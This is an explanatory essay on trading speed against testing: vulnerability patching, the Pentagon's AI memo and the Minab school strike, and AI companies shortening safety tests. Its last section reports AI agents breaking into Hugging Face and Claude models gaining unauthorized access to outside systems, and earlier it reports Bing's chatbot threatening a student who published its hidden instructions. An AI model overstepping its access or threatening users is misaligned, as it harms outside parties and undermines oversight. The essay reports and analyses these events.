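A base rate is how often something happens across all similar cases. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, or 1,363 so far in 2026. Suppose a software vendor tells a company to install all 1,400 of October's fixes tonight, untested, because attackers will use the flaws. The base rate suggests that attackers will use about 20 of the flaws.

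That is a good answer to the claim that every flaw is an emergency, but it does not settle whether to install a particular update. Microsoft combines many Windows fixes into one package. If each flaw has an independent 1.4% chance of exploitation, the chance that attackers will exploit at least one flaw in a package of 100 is 1 − 0.986^100, or about 76%. But attackers who exploit a flaw somewhere may never try it on this company.

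The more serious limit is that nobody knows which 20 flaws attackers will choose. A company that ignored all 1,400 because most are harmless would leave itself open to attacks through those 20.

The 1.4% figure is also uncertain. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploited flaws, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded, partly because the latter has grown as more organizations gained the right to register flaws. Attackers have also had little time to use flaws published last month. Other researchers count differently. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, about a tenth of VulnCheck's figure, though for a shorter period. Even if the share has stayed at 1.4%, a doubling in the number of flaws means that attackers use about twice as many.

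Estimates of how quickly attacks begin disagree even more. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. The figure in the title of Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) comes from the security company Rapid7. Heaton's *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (2026) quotes a median of under two days from another company, Checkmarx.

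These figures presumably cover different sets of flaws. Applied to October's 20 flaws, VulnCheck's median would mean about ten under attack within 80 days, while Rapid7's share would mean about 14 within a week. Either side of an argument over a week of testing could cite a respectable figure, and all three companies sell security products.

AI may well be shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw after its fix is released. Attackers can see from an update what its maker changed, and Google's researchers think attackers are using AI to compare the old and new versions and work out how to exploit computers that don't have the fix yet. In February 2026, one group was exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

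The flaws that AI finds may also be more dangerous than older ones. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of them let an attacker remotely run code on someone else's computer. So far this has not raised the base rate of exploitation. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports VulnCheck's July finding that only 1% had been exploited. But a rate based on past attacks will be slow to show a change in what attackers can do.

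### Sorting the urgent from the rest

For years, many organizations used severity scores, which run from 0 to 10, to decide which flaws to fix first. The score describes how bad an attack through a flaw could be, but is a poor guide to whether one will happen. In *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone* (2026), the consultant Carl Heaton counted 54,012 flaws with scores of 9 or more and found that attackers had used only 1.2% of them. Heaton also reports that about one in nine exploited flaws scored below 7, so a company that fixed only flaws scoring 7 or more would have missed those.

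Attackers had still exploited flaws scoring 9 or more at nearly three times the average rate, which was about 0.4% across the roughly 400,000 flaws in the analysis. The real difference is probably smaller, because Heaton used current scores, which tend to rise after a flaw is published.

A more direct approach is to list the flaws that attackers are known to have used. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian government networks, has kept such a list since 2021. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) notes that only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared on it by mid-October 2026, when the company had already fixed more than 4,000 that year. A team could test 26 fixes quickly and properly.

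In June 2026 CISA ordered civilian agencies to set patching deadlines using four questions: whether the system can be reached from the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. The deadlines are three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next upgrade, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026). In the worst cases agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in.

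This is a sensible way to handle urgency, because the order also specifies what can wait. An agency that cannot safely install a fix within three days may instead switch the system off or disconnect it from the internet. That could give the agency time to test the fix, although people lose the service in the meantime.

The list has two weaknesses. A flaw appears on it only after somebody has noticed an attack, and sometimes not even then. In November 2026 attackers began using five new flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program, within 24 hours of their registration. They attacked decoy computers that VulnCheck had set up to watch for them. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reported almost four weeks later that no OpenEMR flaw was on CISA's list. (Baines works for VulnCheck, which publishes a rival list.)

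Organizations also fail to fix many of the flaws already on the list. Heaton quotes a finding that they completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, and that the median time to fix one had risen from 32 to 43 days. Telling organizations that thousands of other fixes are urgent too would probably make this worse.

False alarms also take up time. Published attack code is normally a sign that a flaw has become more dangerous, but *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) found that fake code written by AI is now common for well-known flaws. Running the code on a test machine can show whether the threat is real.

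### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a series of failures disrupted email, flights, payments and a classified government network. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the explanations the organizations offered.

| Date | Organization | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
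| 11 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and Copilot | A failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the country, for more than four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
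| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal classified network | Maintenance |

United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott also had trouble that week. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage.

The clearest connection to urgent updates is at the NSA. In October, researchers used AI to help find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites. On 27 October, CISA gave civilian agencies until that Thursday to deal with them. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that the extent of successful attacks was unclear. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including at the NSA, did "not come back up"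 after the PHP fixes.

The NSA called the work "scheduled routine maintenance", which is compatible with Clayton's account if the agency had scheduled the fixes. The outage came almost three weeks after CISA's deadline for civilian agencies, so the NSA may have had time to test the fixes. The case shows that security fixes can take down an important network, but not that haste caused this outage.

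Senator Mark Warner went further, saying there was good reason to think the disruptions were "unintended consequences of efforts to make our systems safer", as Grantham-Philips and colleagues report. That explanation fits the NSA case and perhaps Microsoft's, though Microsoft did not explain what its network fix was for. Nothing in the public explanations from JPMorgan Chase or the aviation agency points to a security update.

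Releasing an update slowly does not catch every fault. Microsoft had been installing its fix since the summer, but the defect caused damage months later, during a server upgrade, much as CrowdStrike's missing input was harmless until a rule tried to read it. For faults like these, an organization also needs a tested way to return to the previous version that works even when the computers will not start.

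## The Pentagon's rush to field AI, and the Minab school strike

The Pentagon is hurrying to adopt AI because of a race with rivals. Their progress is much harder to observe than the known flaws that usually lead companies to rush a security update. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces that moving too slowly was the greater risk, and listed testing and security approval among the things to speed up or clear away. He had already cut most of the civilian posts in the office that independently assesses weapons tests.

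Seven weeks after the memo, on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. Anonymous sources told CNN that commanders had set aside warnings about old intelligence to save time. No public evidence connects the strike with the memo, and the error in the target records seems to predate the memo by years.

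### The memo of 9 January

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memo from Hegseth. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He also wrote that the department had to accept that the risks of "not moving fast enough" were greater than those of "imperfect alignment". In a speech at SpaceX the same month, he said "moving too slowly" instead of "not moving fast enough", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

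Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a system does what its developers and users intend. If he meant that, he was accepting some risk that military AI would misbehave. But officials also use it for getting every office to agree, and NPR quotes the line from the speech together with a complaint about committees that take months or years. Giving up some of that agreement would be much less alarming. People who have to apply the memo need to know which meaning he intended.

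The memo's main instructions on speed were:

- Officials must measure how quickly seven leading projects put AI into use, and report every month to the deputy secretary.
- The newest commercial models must reach military users within 30 days of their public release. A supplier's ability to do this becomes a primary criterion for buying its models.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a law.
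- Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war".

The seven projects include AI agents for office work and software that helps commanders with everything from planning a campaign to attacking a target. Each had to show users a first version within six months.

It is unclear whether Hegseth wanted to speed up testing or let programs skip it. He called for eliminating "blockers" to authorizations to operate, test and evaluation, and certification, among other things. On a generous reading, he wanted to remove whatever slows testing down. He also asked for agencies to accept each other's security approvals quickly, which would avoid repeated work without dropping the first check. However, the same list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which makes testing sound like one of the obstacles. In his speech he said the department would treat such barriers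 as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The board can also waive any test that the law doesn't require, rather than speed it up.

The memo's metrics may matter more than the rhetoric. It requires measurements of deployment speed, use and "mission impact", and ties future funding mainly to the last two. Measures of mission impact could reveal some failures. But nobody has to count faults found, near misses, or systems withdrawn after a bad test, so a manager who delays a project to fix something will look worse on the monthly report than one who doesn't.

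### The case for speed

There is a good case for much of this. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* also says that rivals are investing heavily in military AI in ways that threaten security, and GAO, as Congress's auditor, has no obvious reason to exaggerate. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, argues that the department has historically used too little AI. The slow security reviews of cloud services up to 2024 suggest that he is right about at least part of the bureaucracy.

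Slow testing is also particularly unsuited to AI because companies replace their models every few months. By the time a year-long test certified a model, nobody should still be using it. With a 30-day target, testers at least have to work out which checks they can do quickly.

Hegseth gave the best version of the argument in a November 2025 speech about buying weapons, quoted in Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The idea is that somebody bears a risk either way. If officials take three years to approve a better tool, soldiers spend those years fighting with a worse one. This happened to marines in Iraq, who had to wait for mine-resistant vehicles.

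Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept most of this. They think the barriers the Pentagon has removed were "long overdue for removal", but object that the department has not built up its ability to evaluate AI as quickly as it has removed them.

### What evidence the memo offers

Hegseth offered no evidence for the memo's central comparison. The memo doesn't estimate the harm a month's delay would do or how often rushed systems fail, and it gives no example of American forces losing something because AI arrived late. It doesn't name a rival country. A classified annex covers some special projects and may contain more, but the instruction to accept the risk applies to the whole department, most of which will never see the annex.

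The memo's contents point partly the other way. Hegseth wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries in adopting military AI and has combat data "no other military can replicate". A country with a lead has time for some testing, though it could lose that lead by testing too much. During the missile gap of the late 1950s, American officials at least estimated the size of the Soviet force, though their estimate was badly wrong.

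A single comparison is also unlikely to be right for every system, because some faulty systems can do far more harm than others. Suppose that one AI product in five has a serious fault, and a four-week test would find it. For software that drafts routine letters, a fault might do 10 in harm, and delaying a sound product by a week might lose 5 in benefit. On average, testing prevents 2 in harm and loses 16 in benefit, so the department should skip it. For software that selects targets, a fault might do 1,000 in harm, and a week's delay might lose 50. Testing prevents 200 and loses 160, so it is worth doing, even though each week of delay loses ten times as much. The memo sets the same 30-day limit for models in both kinds of software.

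Thirty days is still long enough for a useful test, if the department has people to run one. Kane and Chaudhry warn that rushing could defeat its own purpose, because soldiers will stop using a model if nobody can tell them when it fails. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry say it did not increase its evaluation capacity to match. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the demand for new models within about a month. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but named no office to ensure this and provided no money for it.

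The department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of the seven projects, and by mid-August it had not said how they were going. One missed deadline is weak evidence, but it suggests that something besides testing and approvals was also slowing the projects.

### The weapons-testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The army, navy and other services test their own weapons and write the first evaluations. The office reviews their test plans and writes a separate assessment, in which it may disagree with them. The office is valuable because it does not belong to the service that wants the weapon.

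In May 2025, more than seven months before the AI memo, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and end its contractor support within seven days. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the changes would save $300 million a year. He was abolishing 96 civilian posts, which works out to over $3 million per post, so most of the saving presumably had to come from contractors.

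News reports disagree on whether Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing-oversight office by half or by three-quarters, mainly because they count different things. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* compared all employees before the cut with civilians and service members after it. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gave GAO's later figures, which cover only civilian posts, including vacant ones.

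| What the figures count | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian posts with someone in them | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Employees, in the first news reports | 94 | 45 (30 civilians and 15 service members) | 52% |

The three-quarters figure is the better measure of civilian expertise lost, and half is closer to the loss of people overall. Neither report explains the difference between 94 employees and 106 filled posts. Military Times adds that staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The original order also allowed for 45, counting service members, so some of the recovery may only be a different way of counting.

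A former senior defence official told Defense One at the time that the cut was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services have extensive testing organizations of their own. This is reasonable, since the office gives a second opinion and losing it does not stop the services' own tests. The official added that a change to testing standards would be more serious, but that the order did not seem to include one. In January 2026, the Barrier Removal Board gained the power to waive testing rules that are not set in law, which is closer to such a change.

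GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Each staff member had more programmes to oversee, some in unfamiliar fields such as electronic warfare. Ending the support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies, though it set up new units for cyber and space.

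The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for several years. (Breaking Defense describes 173 as the total before about 90 removals, but GAO's summary gives it as the 2025 total, which fits the fall from 265.) Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled, merged or finished testing them. The office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight, though it also had a strong reason to decide that because it had lost most of its civilian staff.

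The gap is widest in the fast-track route for new weapons, which lets the services skip many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 active fast-track programmes. The cuts cannot fully explain this, because the route falls outside the office's formal mandate. Oversight also seems to have been thin before the cuts, since the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to expand it. The cuts made that expansion very hard. Staff also told the auditors that the services might choose the fast-track route to avoid tests that the law requires for ordinary programmes.

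The auditors warned that weapons might reach troops with unrecorded faults. They reported no case of this, which is only somewhat reassuring because fewer testers will also find fewer cases. Congress had asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization was affecting its work, and by May 2026 the office had missed that deadline.

### Three people for responsible AI

GAO's other audit, in October 2026, covered what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The approach rests on six principles from a 2021 memo, including oversight, verification and monitoring after deployment. In its 2022 plan, the department argued that this would speed up adoption, because people use tools more readily when they trust them.

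The office that runs the programme had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest. The department had reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each filled post, although the armed services and agencies do most of the work themselves. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

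Some of this neglect predates the January memo. The council that coordinates the work stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office, and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Bureaucracies often neglect checks even when nobody has declared an emergency. The memo redefined Responsible AI largely as using models without ideological "tuning" or suppliers' limits on lawful military use. Those criteria have little to do with whether a system works, so the memo has probably made the neglect harder to reverse.

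The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in the field. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. But monitoring matters more when a department wants to deploy first and learn from experience.

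The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had carried out neither by 22 October.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. Less than two weeks later, Turse (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Report* that the US military had blamed its own "targeting error". President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, and said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. In July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible. American responsibility is well supported, including by the military's own early assessments, but the government has not published the findings.

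The number of dead is less certain, though nobody disputes that most of the victims were children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report in July. But *Protest performance ‘Remember Minab’ held in Tehran* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168 as the total, so one of the two reports probably confused the number of children with the total. Turse reported at least 175 deaths. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

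All public explanations of why the strike happened come from anonymous sources. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Pentagon's records listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets noticed that it was a school and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the Pentagon uses to prepare strikes. Superiors missed the note, and the database entry was not changed. At least two databases that imagery analysts used for such notes were also not connected to the official one.

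*Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026) reposts a summary of Bloomberg's article by the Russian broadcaster RT. RT has an interest in embarrassing the United States, but the opening of the original article, quoted in *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* (LampLighter, 2026), also mentions the missed remark and the unconnected systems. If the account is right, urgency had nothing to do with this first failure, because the Pentagon had at least six years to connect the databases or copy a single note between them.

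Urgency played a part in the second failure. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that the databases warned users when intelligence about a target was severely out of date, but that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. This is the most damaging claim in the case, and the public cannot yet check it.

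The United States had some reason to hurry. Surprise is most valuable in the first hours of a war, before the enemy can move or hide people and equipment. The United States was also attacking about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If rechecking each target took an analyst two hours, 100 analysts would need 20 hours to recheck them all.

But the United States and Israel had chosen when to start, so they largely set the deadline themselves. Commanders also needed to recheck only the targets with a warning. They could have struck the others first and left the doubtful ones for the second day, when the buildings would still have been there. A quick check is most likely to find a problem in an old record. An analyst had recognized the school in 2019, so another probably would have too.

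### Whether AI was to blame

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's model Claude inside Palantir's Maven targeting software to find and rank targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Many people therefore suspected that AI had chosen the school. In March, the news outlet Semafor reported that its sources blamed people, not AI.

Bloomberg reported a different view in September, from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. They listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan summarizes that investigation but overstates it in the headline, which says the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike.

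The two sets of sources may disagree less than they seem to. AI did not create the false record, which existed years before Claude, and if CNN's sources are right, it did not make commanders ignore the warnings. But software that ranks hundreds of targets in a day lets people approve them faster than anyone can look at them, and an analyst who had spent hours on the site might have noticed the school. If so, people were responsible for trusting old data in a process that AI had made fast. Nobody has shown publicly whether Maven proposed this target or it came from an older list, and the answer would settle much of the argument.

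For the same reason, the strike is weak evidence about the January memo. Maven dates from 2017, and the broken link between the databases also long predates the memo. No source has said that the commanders had Hegseth's instructions about AI in mind.

### The investigation

The military normally reviews a strike in three stages. Within about a week of the Minab strike, it had finished the first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the missiles hit the intended target. Their findings indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the available intelligence to explain what happened. As of early July, nobody had ordered this third stage, according to CNN's three sources, who called this unprecedented for such a notable strike.

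A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources said both could have gone ahead. The third stage could have given the general useful evidence. An outside general is a better judge of fault than an agency whose own intelligence may have been wrong, but the third stage does not assign fault.

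The sources suggested another motive. In 2025 the same agency had assessed American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and concluded that they had not "obliterated" the programme, contradicting Trump's claim that they had. The agency's director later lost his job. One source said senior leaders did not want a repeat. This is plausible, but it is only one source's view of the leaders' motives.

The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command held it back. The official said more investigation was needed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. That may justify withholding a final verdict, but other officers needed the practical lessons much sooner. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from their interviews, although it could have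 helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake. In the January memo, Hegseth had asked for feedback from the field "within days not years".

In July about two dozen Democratic senators wrote that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting" of the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered the demand. When asked that month whether he would release the findings, Trump said he would have to speak to the generals and doubted that there could be a conclusive report.

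On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release the report until after the congressional elections on 3 November at the earliest. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the report had been almost finished for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) gives the same account and quotes an analyst who thought the administration did not want to remind voters of the strike. Both outlets are openly hostile to the administration, but the date is hard to explain by a need for further investigation.

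The Pentagon did not appear to have released the report by early December. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the midterms, and from January 2027 their committee chairs will be able to demand the report by subpoena. Hegseth may not be the one who has to answer them, because Trump has been asking advisers whether Hegseth should keep his job, according to CBS News' *Trump asking advisers if Hegseth should stay after midterm losses, sources say* (2026).

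## AI companies, shortened testing and the argument from competition

AI companies make much the same argument about each other as the Pentagon makes about rival countries. They argue that if a competitor will soon release an equally powerful model, a long safety test only loses them their lead. Since 2023 employees and reporters have described several launches with shortened tests or late safety documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have also changed their written safety policies to allow for what competitors might do. In late 2026 the two companies faced urgent pressure to stop work instead, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked them to pause their research on cryptography.

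### Shorter tests, from Bing to Mythos 5

Microsoft began letting the public try its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, a day after Google announced a rival. Within ten days the chatbot had produced messages urging a New York Times reporter to leave his wife and threatening a student who had published its hidden instructions. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the software, that the company had not fully expected people to chat with it for entertainment, and that the only way to improve such a product was to let people use it. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five questions.

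The harm was small and Microsoft limited it within days, so this was a fair defence of learning from users. But the reporter found the fault in one two-hour conversation, and a tester could have done the same. The New York Times later reported that Microsoft had also tried an early version of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot, on some users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

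OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that July that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. According to the Wall Street Journal, a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In a safety document published that August, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness just inside "medium", a level at which its rules still permitted release. If that rating is right, the hurry did little harm. But OpenAI had chosen the date itself, and another week of testing would have done little harm to anyone outside the company.

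In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well explain much of the time saved, but someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. A test lasting a few days would have to be much better, as well as faster, to find those.

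The same spring, Google released a trial version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published the model's safety document. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. The second claim makes the delay harder to excuse, because a company that has finished its tests only has to write up the results. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety document and said that the model was not a frontier model (one at the limit of what AI can do).

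Outside tests were still short in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model that June. METR (2026) described these as a minimal set for a quick estimate. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities, although METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to take over research projects lasting several weeks. More time alone would not have revealed that limit, because METR also needed harder tasks.

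### "A rival will release it anyway"

The argument from competition is serious. If a careless company is about to release a dangerous model, a careful company that waits may lose customers and influence while the public gets the dangerous model anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds that a leading company can show the rest of the industry how to build AI responsibly, which he calls a "race to the top". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Amodei says this works far better "if the company practicing [responsible methods] is at the frontier".

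The argument depends on three premises, and evidence could count for or against each of them.

| Premise | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The rival is close | Independent tests of both companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and an estimate of the gap in weeks |
| The rival is less careful | The same safety tests on both companies' models, and a comparison of their safeguards and accidents |
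| Delay changes nothing except who leads | What rivals did when a company actually delayed |

A company's lead matters only relative to the length of the test. A company that is eight weeks ahead can run a four-week test and still release first. If it is two weeks ahead, the same test puts its rival ahead for two weeks, and the company then has to explain what harm that would do. Outsiders can compare public models fairly easily, but both companies also have stronger unreleased ones. A company guessing at a rival's secret progress could be badly wrong, as American officials were about Soviet missiles.

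The evidence that one leading company is much more careful than another is mixed. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Claude models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems in four incidents, though none was as severe. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that Anthropic avoided a worse accident partly by luck, and that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Mowshowitz,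 in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the lapses Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report included a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The premise that rivals are less careful may be truer of other companies, but a company that relies on it should name the rival it means.

Recent experience also counts somewhat against the claim that delay changes nothing. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 it had paused parts of its Astra model's development after tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. On 18 August, according to X-Risk Daily, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research systems. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that by late September Anthropic had also reported slowing some of its training for safety. So when one company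 slows down, others sometimes do too. However, both companies had just had accidents, so each might have slowed down regardless of what the other did.

Amodei also lists delaying Mythos among the sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety. Anthropic remained one of the leading companies afterwards, which suggests that a company can delay some releases without falling behind. His idea of a race to the top is also somewhat at odds with the third premise. If rivals copy a leader's safeguards, they might copy its pauses too, although they would give up more by pausing.

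Even a company that is right about its rival adds some risk. Suppose a release by the careful company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and one by the rival has a 3% chance. The chance of a disaster is then 3% if only the rival goes ahead and almost 4% if both do. The careful company would make the world safer by joining in only if the rival followed its example and cut its own risk from 3% to about 2% or less.

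This calculation is too harsh where the danger comes from customers. A criminal who cannot use the careful company's model may turn to the rival's, so a safer model can replace a dangerous one. But each company's accidents in training and testing add to the total harm. The attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own test, so customers' choice of company would not have affected it.

The companies also have a large financial interest in keeping pace. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI decided to limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. That decision is a good example of a middle option between releasing everything and releasing nothing.

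### Competitors in the safety policies

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards they require. OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It reasoned that such a release could raise the world's "baseline risk of severe harm" and reduce the effect of OpenAI's own safeguards.

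Anthropic already had a similar clause in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It could lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic otherwise promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready, but it dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. In the new policy, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

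| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may do | Reduce its required safeguards | Continue even if it cannot show that its safeguards are adequate |
| What a rival must do first | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Nothing in particular |
| What still limits the company | It must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival | It must publish regular risk reports and safety plans, and consider delay in some circumstances |

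OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Anthropic's argument, because outsiders can see whether a rival has released a system and whether OpenAI has announced a change. OpenAI still judges whether the rival's safeguards are comparable. Anthropic predicts what would happen if it paused, which nobody can observe unless it pauses.

According to Time, Anthropic would consider a delay under the new policy if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If two companies followed a rule like this and each believed the other was ahead, both could carry on, however dangerous they thought their models were.

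Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A promise can be too rigid, and a company that intends to break one under pressure does better to withdraw it openly. But the old promise was useful because it applied when keeping it was difficult. To its credit, Anthropic slowed some of its training in 2026 without being obliged to, but outsiders have much less to hold it to if it decides differently next time.

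On 18 November 2026 a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that the organizers also cited the dropped promise. By the organizers' count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

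The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably had different reasons for signing. The statement challenges the description of Anthropic as the careful competitor, which must be true for Anthropic's argument to work. It does not refute the competition argument, because a company can be unsafe and still be safer than whoever would replace it.

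### What METR could check

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk from misalignment was low. On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July.

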